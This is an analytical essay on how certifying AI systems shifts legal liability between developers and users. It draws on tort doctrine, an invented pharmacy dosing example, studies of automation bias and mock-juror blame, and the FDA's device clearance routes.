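# How certification of an AI system shifts blame away from the people who rely on it

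## What a certificate can do to liability, and why it matters who is shielded

Certification of an AI system is a formal finding, by a body other than the system's user, that the system meets a stated standard. Depending on the industry, people also call it clearance, approval, authorisation or conformity assessment. Its main purpose is to keep dangerous systems off the market. But if something goes wrong, anyone sued for relying on the system can also argue in their defence that someone competent had already checked it. How much this argument helps, and whom it helps, varies widely between countries and industries.

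A dispute of this kind involves four parties. The developer builds the system and puts it on the market. The certifier, a public agency or a private body, makes the finding. The downstream user relies on the system, and may be a deployer (an organisation, such as a hospital or an airline, that uses someone else's system) or an individual professional, driver or employee who acts on its output. The injured person usually had no say in choosing the system and may not know that one was involved.

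Suppose a chain of pharmacies buys a dispensing machine whose AI software reads prescriptions, picks the drug and prints the dose on the label. A public agency has approved it. The machine then misreads 5 milligrams as 50, the pharmacist hands over the packet without checking it, and the customer ends up in hospital. If she sues the pharmacist or the chain, she will normally claim negligence, which is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Lawyers call that level of care the standard of care. Here the two sides will argue about whether a reasonable pharmacist would have read the label.

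She could also sue the developer under strict product liability, which makes a maker pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Many American courts base their version on section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, one of the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law. Under that section, a seller can owe damages even after taking "all possible care". This claim is harder to bring over AI because, as *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) points out, American courts have typically classed standalone software as a service, not a product. A dispensing machine counts as a product, but the same software sold as an app might not.

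### From no effect to immunity

The law can give the agency's approval anything from no weight at all to the power to end the case.

In Pennsylvania, a product's compliance with safety standards carries no weight in at least some strict liability cases. Michael Sullivan fell when the platform of his mobile scaffold collapsed, and he sued the maker, Werner, and the retailer, Lowe's, for defective design. The defendants' expert would have testified that the scaffold met federal workplace-safety rules and an industry standard, but the trial judge excluded that evidence. During deliberations the jurors asked whether the federal safety agency inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the agency. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defence counsel first covered the certification stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million. On appeal, Justice Mundy (2023), in *Sullivan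 v. Werner Company*, upheld the exclusion because strict liability concerns the condition of the product, whereas compliance bears on how reasonably the maker behaved and could distract a jury. The ruling's future is uncertain because only three justices joined the main opinion, as a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra noted. The defendants counted at least 45 states that admit such evidence.

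In those states the approval is usually evidence and no more. The pharmacist's lawyer tells the jury about it, the customer's lawyer replies that the label showed ten times the normal dose, and the jury weighs one against the other. *Evidence of Compliance* (Wittlin, 2024) distinguishes three things the approval might be evidence of. Compliance may bear on whether the defendant behaved reasonably. It may work like an expert's opinion that the product is safe enough. Or it may be indirect proof of some specific fact on which the agency relied. Wittlin thinks the expert-opinion reading fits the usual reasoning best, but finds it troubling, partly because jurors may be unable to judge how good the opinion is. The customer's lawyer also can't cross-examine an approval sticker as they could an expert witness.

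Approval has more force when it creates a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as true until the other side brings evidence against it. If the court presumes that a pharmacist acted reasonably in trusting an approved machine, the customer loses unless she can show, for instance, that staff had already seen the machine misread doses. This matters most when there is little evidence, as will often be the case with AI because the developer tends to hold the test results and error logs.

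At its strongest, an approval defeats the claim. It may give the defendant an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove but which succeeds even if the claimant's case is otherwise sound, or an immunity, which stops the suit at the outset. Legislatures often attach conditions to such protection, and lawyers then call it a safe harbour. Haykel describes freedom from liability as the "carrot" offered in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In the United States, federal law can have much the same effect by preempting, or displacing, state injury claims.

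### Why compliance is usually only evidence

Under the ordinary American rule, a defendant that complied with a safety statute can still be found negligent. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, traces this rule to a nineteenth-century accident at a railroad crossing. The railroad had taken the precautions required by statute, but the US Supreme Court rejected its argument that this was enough. The Court reasoned that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what ordinary care would require at every crossing, so a jury had to consider the particular one. The Restatement (Second) made this a general rule for negligence, and section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability applies it to product design and warnings. A jury may consider a product's compliance with a safety statute or regulation, but can still find the product defective.

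The traditional reason courts don't treat compliance as conclusive proof of due care is that most such standards are minimum standards. A regulator who sets a minimum has decided that anything below it is unacceptable, but not that everything above it is good enough. This also explains an asymmetry that defendants resent. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim, while obeying the statute is not conclusive proof of due care. The Mackinac Center's *The Use of Independent Standards* gives another reason for the courts' reluctance, which is that producers would have less incentive to improve on a standard if they knew that meeting it protected them from suit.

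Many lawyers think that the rule undervalues regulators. A 1991 American Law Institute study argued for a stronger defence because agencies have expertise and see a whole field of risk, while a jury sees one injured person. *Using the Regulatory Compliance Defense in Products Liability Cases in Virginia* (Quinn and Buchanan, 2005) argues, as defence lawyers would, that if a manufacturer did what experts decided would make a product safe, lay jurors should not second-guess those experts. Its model of good practice is a Texas case in which the judge told jurors that compliance with government safety standards was "strong and substantial evidence" that a product was not defective. The case is an awkward model because the experts' knowledge later went out of date. The product was asbestos insulation, and the manufacturer's evidence was that its dust stayed below five million particles per cubic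 foot, a level generally considered safe until the end of the 1960s.

Geistfeld's answer to the critics seems the best one available. Courts can defer completely to a regulator and still find a compliant defendant liable. Deference means respecting what the regulator decided, and a regulator that set only a minimum standard made no decision about the extra precaution at issue. The official comment to section 4 takes a similar approach. Under it, a judge may treat compliance as conclusive where the standard is recent, addresses the design feature in dispute, and came out of a full, fair and expert process. Where the maker withheld necessary information from the agency, compliance deserves little or no weight.

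Those conditions are hard for an AI system to meet. A certifier may have tested the dispensing machine on typed prescriptions for adults, while the case may concern a handwritten one for a child. Software can also change after approval, so the version in use at the time may not be the one the certifier examined.

### A shield for the developer is not a shield for the user

The compliance rule developed around defendants who had themselves complied. The railroad took the required precautions, and Werner built the scaffold. The pharmacist in the example instead bought a machine that someone else made to someone else's standard. Her defence is reasonable reliance, which courts have long been wary of. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court considered injuries from a car with a defective wheel that Buick had bought from a reputable manufacturer. According to the summary in Open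 Casebook's *Products Liability*, buying the wheel did not relieve Buick of its duty to inspect, and as the maker of the finished car it had to put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests". Buick was a manufacturer and not just a user, so the case does not settle the pharmacist's position. It is still a useful comparison, because a neural network, unlike a wheel, mostly cannot be checked with ordinary and simple tests.

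A legislature that wants certification to carry legal protection can give it to either party or to both, with very different results.

| Who has the shield | Who may still have to pay | Whose reason to take care weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Developer and user | Nobody's |
| Developer only | User, if careless | The developer's |
| User only | Developer, if the system was defective or carelessly built | The user's |
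| Both | Nobody the injured person can sue for relying on or building the system | Both |

If only the developer is shielded and the pharmacist took reasonable care, the customer recovers nothing from either. If only the pharmacist is shielded, the customer has to prove a case against the developer, and the developer has to have the money to pay. The certifier could in principle be liable for a wrong finding. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a chapter of a report on AI accountability by a US Commerce Department agency, leaves open whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits.

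### Should the user have one?

The simplest argument for protecting users is that they cannot inspect what they rely on. A pharmacist reading a label cannot examine the model that produced it, rerun the model's tests or see how often the model fails elsewhere. Economists who study accident law add that liability should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When the software is flawed, that party is usually the developer, who can fix the flaw once for every pharmacy in the country.

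Another worry is scapegoating. In a car, the crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the reverse, in which a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, protecting the technology's reputation. Its main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged as it was designed to, and control passed to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring computers. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. News reports focused on the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft.

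Certification helped shift the blame to the pilot. Elish explains that, under the applicable standards, an autopilot functions correctly as long as it gives the human pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research has found that people do badly at such sudden handovers, but no certificate covered the handover. Because the autopilot had officially worked correctly, the failure could only be attributed to the pilot.

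Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and notes that the pattern is not universal. When a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technician had no way to know anything was wrong. So the crumple zone is a strong argument for protecting people who had no real chance to prevent the harm, but a much weaker one for protecting a pharmacist who had the wrong dose printed in front of her.

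The first argument against shielding users is that they know things the developer and the certifier can't easily find out. Salesforce, which sells AI tools, argued in its comments to NTIA that its customers, not Salesforce, know the risk of harm to the people affected. Salesforce has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is often true. Haykel recounts the case of Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's. Air Canada knew its own fare rules and could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against them.

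Another objection is that the shield removes a financial reason for the user to check, and deprives the injured person of a defendant, often the one easiest to reach and best insured. Companies may also seek the certificate for the sake of the shield. The Future Society, an AI policy group, warned NTIA of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to escape liability.

### A $20 check

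Immunity from liability does damage when it removes the reason to make a check that would prevent more harm than it costs. Suppose a second look at the label costs the pharmacy $20 in staff time and catches 80% of the machine's errors, and each missed error does $10,000 of harm. If the machine errs once in 100 prescriptions, each unchecked prescription carries $100 of expected harm, and a second look removes $80 of it. A pharmacy that has to pay for harm it could have prevented will check, because the $20 check saves it $80 in expected liability. An immune pharmacy has no liability to reduce, so it skips the check and saves $20 per prescription, while its customers bear $80 more in expected harm.

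Now let the machine improve until it errs once in 1,000. The second look still costs $20 but prevents only $8 of expected harm, so it wastes $12 each time. The break-even point is the error rate *p* at which

*p* × 0.8 × $10,000 = $20,

which gives *p* = 1 in 400. Above that rate somebody should look, and below it nobody should.

In theory, then, a pharmacy with the better machine doesn't need immunity. A reasonable person does not spend $20 to prevent $8 of harm, so a pharmacy that skips the check is not negligent. On this textbook view, immunity changes behaviour only where the check was worth making. In a real trial, though, the jury meets a customer with $10,000 of injuries and hears that a $20 check would probably have spared her. Preventing one such error takes 1,250 checks on average, at a total cost of $25,000, but the jury never meets the other 1,249 customers. Pharmacies that fear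 this kind of hindsight will keep paying for checks that aren't worth the cost, and that is a respectable reason to give them some protection.

How much protection a certificate should give depends on how the machine's errors are distributed. Suppose that one prescription in 20 is for a child, and that the machine errs on 1 in 100 of those and on 1 in 1,900 of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 1 in 1,000, and a certifier could truthfully report that figure. But a pharmacist can see which prescriptions are for children, and if she checks only those labels, she prevents $80 of harm for each $20 she spends. Blanket immunity removes her employer's reason to pay for those checks, whereas a presumption that no longer applies when staff ignored a known weakness would preserve it.

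Who should be liable also depends on the developer's costs. At 1 error in 100, checking a million prescriptions costs pharmacies $20 million and prevents $80 million of harm. If the developer could remove the same errors for $2 million, it would be the cheapest cost avoider, and shielding the pharmacies while keeping the developer liable would make sense. All of this assumes that people check more carefully when they have money at stake, which psychologists have tested by experiment.

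### When to use regulation and liability together

Certification acts before anyone is harmed and liability acts afterwards, and a state can use either or both. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the standard economic account of this choice, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell names four factors that decide it. The first favours liability when private parties understand a risk better than an authority does, because liability lets them act on what they know. Two other factors favour regulation: the party at fault might be unable to pay for all the harm, or might never be sued. The fourth is administrative cost. Shavell concludes that existing law broadly follows this logic, leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health or the environment.

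Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, then considers a society that relies on only regulation or only liability. Regulation alone fails because the regulator knows too little about each risk, and liability alone fails because people who might escape suit or be unable to pay have less incentive to take care. Either may be better than the other, but using both is generally best.

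In the pharmacy example, if only half of the injured customers sue, the pharmacy expects to pay for half of the harm, so checking is worthwhile for the pharmacy only when the error rate is above 1 in 200. Between 1 in 400 and 1 in 200, checking is worthwhile overall, but the pharmacy skips it. This dilution is probably worse for AI than for scaffolds because, as NTIA observed, people may struggle to prove or even recognise that an AI system harmed them. A required standard can make up for part of the lost incentive. Because liability still applies in unusual cases, the regulator can set a standard that suits the ordinary case without foreseeing every exception. This is an economic reason to treat compliance as evidence rather than as a complete defence.

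Shavell's argument concerns a party who faces both regulation and liability for its own conduct. A user shielded by the developer's certificate is in a different position, because the agency examined the machine and perhaps its instructions but did not observe the pharmacist reading labels. If the approval also protects her from negligence claims, neither regulation nor liability covers her own care, unless the approval came with enforceable duties for users or a professional body supervises her.

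## Experiments on checking machines and on blaming their users

The pharmacy example was based on the assumption that people will do the $20 check if they are liable for mistakes. No experiment seems to have tested this with real legal liability, but psychologists have come fairly close. They have studied how people supervise machines that mostly work for more than thirty years, and in a few experiments they also varied how accountable people were for the result. In newer experiments, ordinary adults act as jurors and say whom they blame when a person relies on an AI system, or overrules it, and someone gets hurt.

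### Why people stop checking

Psychologists distinguish automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works, from automation bias, which is following a machine's advice, or relying on its lack of a warning, despite other available evidence that it is wrong. A pharmacist who has stopped reading labels is complacent. A pharmacist who reads the label, sees that 50 milligrams looks far too high, and hands over the packet anyway because the machine is normally right is showing automation bias.

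The standard experiment on complacency comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Volunteers flew a desktop flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low, for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than the others. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures well whether the routine was constant or not.

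So people were able to monitor the machine, but they monitored it less carefully when it behaved predictably and other work competed for their attention. Conditions in a pharmacy on a busy afternoon are similar.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure complacency, sums up research in which people were more likely to become complacent about highly reliable systems, particularly systems that don't explain what they are doing. Using a less reliable system only partly solves the problem, because people supervising a poor one still caught fewer errors than people who did the whole task by hand. Certification ought to pick out the more reliable systems, which are the ones people watch least.

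A machine can also mislead people by giving no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that the response rate of the students with the aid never came close to that of the students who relied on the flight instruments alone, even though both groups had the same instruments.

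In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that experts as well as novices are susceptible to complacency and automation bias. Practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If they are right, a line in the manual telling users to verify every output will do little by itself, yet a court may well treat that line as proof that the user knew she had to check.

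### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The clearest demonstration in medicine is a mammography study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the system, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

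The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system that is wrong on 12 cases in 40 for long. The experiment is still useful for thinking about certificates because a description of a new product and ten good answers were enough to win the radiologists' trust.

Two newer trials used real language models. In the first, run in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The experimenters planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians whose advice had no planted errors scored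 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

That result is a little weaker than it looks because every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so we can't tell how well they would have done alone. Part of the 14 points may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from following bad advice. The trial does suggest that training and a free choice whether to use the tool were not enough to protect doctors from its errors.

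In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer first without help. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that retrieves and cites medical sources. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

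In 48 cases, the physician was right and the machine was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the citations supported the machine's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions on which a wrong answer comes with a plausible source may be harder. But the drop from 92% to 34.8% is large enough to take seriously, and it suggests that doctors are less likely to reject a machine's mistake when something appears to support it. A certificate also provides support, though for the whole system and not for a particular answer.

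*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a paper from Columbia University, found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The deference was particularly strong among physicians who first saw a language model's explanation. A hospital can change this order without changing the model by having doctors commit to an answer before they see the system's suggestion.

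Both trials with named systems used older models. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but if the complacency research carries over, doctors will catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

### Having to answer for the result

Nobody in the experiments so far faced any consequence for trusting the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) added one in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Their volunteers again worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right. They held some volunteers accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, or a narrower aspect of the task such as response speed, and held others accountable for nothing.

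People who were held accountable for overall performance or for accuracy showed less automation bias. They made fewer errors of omission (missing events that the aid failed to report) and fewer errors of commission (following the aid when it was wrong). The researchers traced omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commissions partly to ignoring other information and partly to believing that the machine's judgement was superior.

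The effect of accountability depended on what people were accountable for. If a pharmacist is accountable only for how many prescriptions she fills per hour, there is no reason to expect that to make her read labels.

This is the best evidence for the assumption behind the $20 check, but it comes from students in a simulator. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of modern computerised cockpits and found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on performance. Afterwards, they noticed that pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

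There are at least two possible explanations. The pilots may already have felt fully answerable for flying safely, as most pilots presumably do, so an experimenter's instructions could not add much. Or careful people may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. The experiment cannot show which is right, and there has been little further work. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins noted that few studies of accountability deal with people and automation, since most concern people answering to other people.

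The experiments therefore support only the claim that accountability for accuracy can make people check a machine more carefully. Nobody has shown that shielding them from liability would make them check less, and inferring this from the experiments takes some guesswork. In the laboratory, people are certain to be held personally to account within the hour. A negligence claim is unlikely to arise from any given error, may take years, and usually ends with an insurer paying. If liability barely motivated the pharmacist to begin with, removing it may change little, because she would still answer to her employer and licensing board and would still not want to harm a patient.

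The effect on her employer could be larger. The chain decides how many pharmacists work each shift, how long each has per prescription, and whether the written procedure includes a second look. An immune chain saves money by cutting all three. Its pharmacists might then check less well, since people in the 1993 experiment monitored the machine well when they had nothing else to do and badly when they were busy. A shield would then weaken checking mainly through staffing and procedure, and much less through the pharmacist's own thinking. None of these experiments tested organisations, so this too is inference, but it seems more plausible than the idea that a pharmacist thinks about her legal exposure each time she picks up a packet.

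### Does a certificate itself make people trust a machine?

Certification might reduce checking even if it didn't change the law, because people trust a certified system more. Few experiments have tested this, and their results conflict.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that trust seals on AI systems generally made no difference to people's trust, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. One group got a human adviser and the other three got an AI. The AI had either no quality label, a certificate from TÜV, which inspects German cars and is known to almost every German, or a statement from the bank that it had been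 mathematically proven to respect the client's preferences.

The labels had little effect on trust or on how much money people handed over. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.16 for the unlabelled AI, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the mathematically verified one. People handed over an average of about €51,700 to the unlabelled AI, €54,500 to the certified one and €56,000 to the verified one, and these differences were too small to rule out chance. News that the investment had made or lost money affected trust much more than the labels did.

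The study's design may explain some of this, because participants read that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Most certificates carry no such warning, and people who see only a logo may assume that certification guarantees much more.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Across three experiments, a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised people's trust in an AI system and their stated intention to use it, and a label that listed the principles behind it had a larger effect. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled ones less. The first experiment recruited 128 people through social media and direct messages, so its sample was not very representative.

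Patients seem to care about approval as well. Researchers asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system had diagnosed their rash and to choose between two versions of the visit. According to NEJM Clinician, the versions differed in whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, who had vetted it and what data it was trained on. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made people about 11% more likely to prefer a visit, according to EndoAI (2026), a medical AI news site. Certification by the Mayo Clinic had a similar effect, and certification by a local hospital made them 8% more likely to prefer it. The presence of a clinician had a larger effect than any of these, at 18%.

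Differences in who certified the system probably explain some of the disagreement, since people gave a local hospital less credit than the FDA and ignored seals from bodies they didn't trust. A larger problem is that the researchers asked consumers and patients about trust, preferences and hypothetical sums of money, but none recorded whether professionals checked a system's output less when they knew it was certified. A simple experiment could test this by giving two groups of pharmacists the same machine with the same errors, telling only one group that an agency had approved it, and counting the labels each group reads.

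### Whom jurors blame

The other half of the evidence is about what happens after the harm. Real verdicts about AI are rare and most malpractice claims settle, so researchers ask ordinary adults to judge invented cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described to participants a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. In some versions the system recommended the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks, and in others a nonstandard 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating points to less liability. About 2,000 Americans took part, and the researchers kept 1,356 after excluding those who failed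 comprehension checks or whose responses were unusable for other reasons.

Three of the same researchers and other colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and use no lay juries in these cases. Laypeople's average ratings were as follows.

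| What the AI recommended and what the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, doctor accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, doctor rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, doctor accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, doctor rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

Participants in the 2020 experiment judged a doctor most favorably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care, and least favorably for rejecting it. The results for nonstandard advice surprised legal scholars, many of whom had expected jurors to punish a doctor who departed from standard care because a computer suggested it. Participants judged a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice slightly more favorably than one who ignored that advice and gave the standard dose.

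Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication, and the pattern held, but the effect was smaller. The penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, and the small advantage of accepting nonstandard advice nearly disappeared. German physicians also rated a colleague who accepted standard advice higher than one who rejected it (6.03 versus 5.31).

These experiments cannot show whether the AI's approval helped the doctor who followed its advice. Tobia and colleagues came closest to testing reliance on a certified system, because they told every participant that the system had all the relevant regulatory approvals. But approval was the same in every version, so the experiment does not show how participants would have judged a doctor who used an unapproved system. It also had no version without AI, so it shows only that accepting the advice looks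 better than rejecting it, not that having the advice helps.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality, and included a version without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. That share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed but the radiologist had overruled the AI.

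The most relevant case for someone who relied on a certified system that turned out to be wrong is the one in which the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake. The AI's matching error helped the radiologist only a little. It helped much more when participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it passes as clear that in fact contain something. Support for the patient then fell to one-third. Presumably people reasoned that if a system that rarely misses a bleed had missed this one, the bleed must have been hard to see.

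Nobody in that experiment was told that the AI was certified, but hearing its error rate cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third, with no change in the law. A certifier could establish that rate, and a defence lawyer could cite it in court. A certificate that reports a low error rate may therefore protect a user with juries even where legislation does not, though a certificate without an error rate might protect her much less.

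The threat of a lawsuit may push professionals to defer to a machine instead of making them more careful, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the $20 check. A radiologist who looks again, disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong is in a worse position than one who never had an AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Radiologists are therefore safer agreeing, at least whenever the AI flags something, and patients then undergo extra scans and worry. Protecting a radiologist from liability when she honestly disagrees with an AI might improve her judgement, but protecting her only when she follows it would make the problem worse.

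Blame also depends on how the radiologist reached her decision. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a 2026 follow-up in which 282 people read about the same kind of missed bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When she had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, although her error and the patient's injury were the same.

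This is the most hopeful result in the juror experiments, because the Columbia research also supports reading first without the AI as a way to catch errors. The second reading takes time, but jurors seem to reward the kind of care one would want from a user, and a presumption in favour of certified systems could protect only users who first read without the AI.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

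In these experiments participants judged a single doctor. A real jury often has to divide fault between several parties, and it cannot assign any to the AI, which is not a legal person and has no money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign blame they would have liked to give to the AI. Each of their 199 American participants read two of four stories: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, or a loss of business data. Participants divided fault between the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

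About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. How much of this blame then moved to the user or the victim depends on how one counts. For example, three participants each gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another spread the 15% among the victim, the company and the user in proportion to the blame they already had, which left them with 12%, 47% and 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

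Compared with a baseline in which the company absorbs everything, blame moved to the user, the victim or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%). Compared with a proportional split, it did so in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is the more cautious estimate, because in those 26 answers people gave the user or victim more blame than rescaling alone would explain. Even that estimate may be a little high. Nobody divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift could have come from people changing their minds.

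The result fits Elish's crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs blame for an automated system. It also adds the victim, whom Elish's account leaves out. In many American states, a victim's own share of fault reduces her compensation or, in some, eliminates it.

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants how their percentages would determine the damages paid. Different groups learned about different legal rules, including one that bars a victim from recovering anything if she is even slightly at fault. The explanation had little effect on their answers. Among those who learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Participants generally did not change their findings of fault to get the victim paid. The researchers conclude that making careless companies and users each liable for the full damages would carry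 little risk of jurors inventing fault, and would help victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay.

This experiment didn't vary approval status either, so none of these mock-juror studies did. But removing the AI from the list is the nearest anyone has come to simulating a legal shield, because an immune user would be a party who cannot pay, much as the AI was here. If a statute took the pharmacist and her employer out of the case, jurors who blamed them would have to blame someone else. Some would blame the developer. Others, if they behaved like these participants, would shift some of the blame to the customer, who had always taken 5 milligrams but swallowed a tablet marked 50.

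## Medical AI cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, software that reads medical scans counts as a medical device, and the FDA normally has to authorise it before a company can sell it. The FDA has three main ways of doing this. A patient injured by a badly designed device can usually sue the maker if the device went through the quickest review, but usually can't if it went through the most thorough one. None of the three protects the doctor who used the device.

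### Three routes to market

The route depends mostly on risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I (the lowest risk), powered wheelchairs in Class II, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves in Class III. Most AI devices are in Class II.

Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and submits evidence that its own device has the same intended use. The new device must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees that the two devices are "substantially equivalent", the maker can start selling the new one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route does not require prospective testing on people. The predicate may itself have been cleared by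 comparison with an older device, so a gap in the evidence can carry over to later devices.

De Novo classification is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but whose risks the FDA thinks it can manage with controls such as performance standards. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later makers can use the device as a predicate for their own 510(k) applications.

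Most new Class III devices without a suitable predicate go through premarket approval. The maker submits all known studies of the device, a full account of its components and manufacture, and the proposed label. The FDA may consult outside experts, and it approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness after weighing the likely benefits against the risks. After approval, the maker needs permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness. According to figures from 1987, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) notification.

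Nearly all FDA-authorized medical AI has come through the agency's 510(k) pathway. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) used submission numbers to sort the 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI devices as of 5 September 2026.

| Route | What the maker has to show | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 | 96.2% |
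| De Novo classification | Safety and effectiveness of a new kind of device, given suitable controls | 40 | 2.5% |
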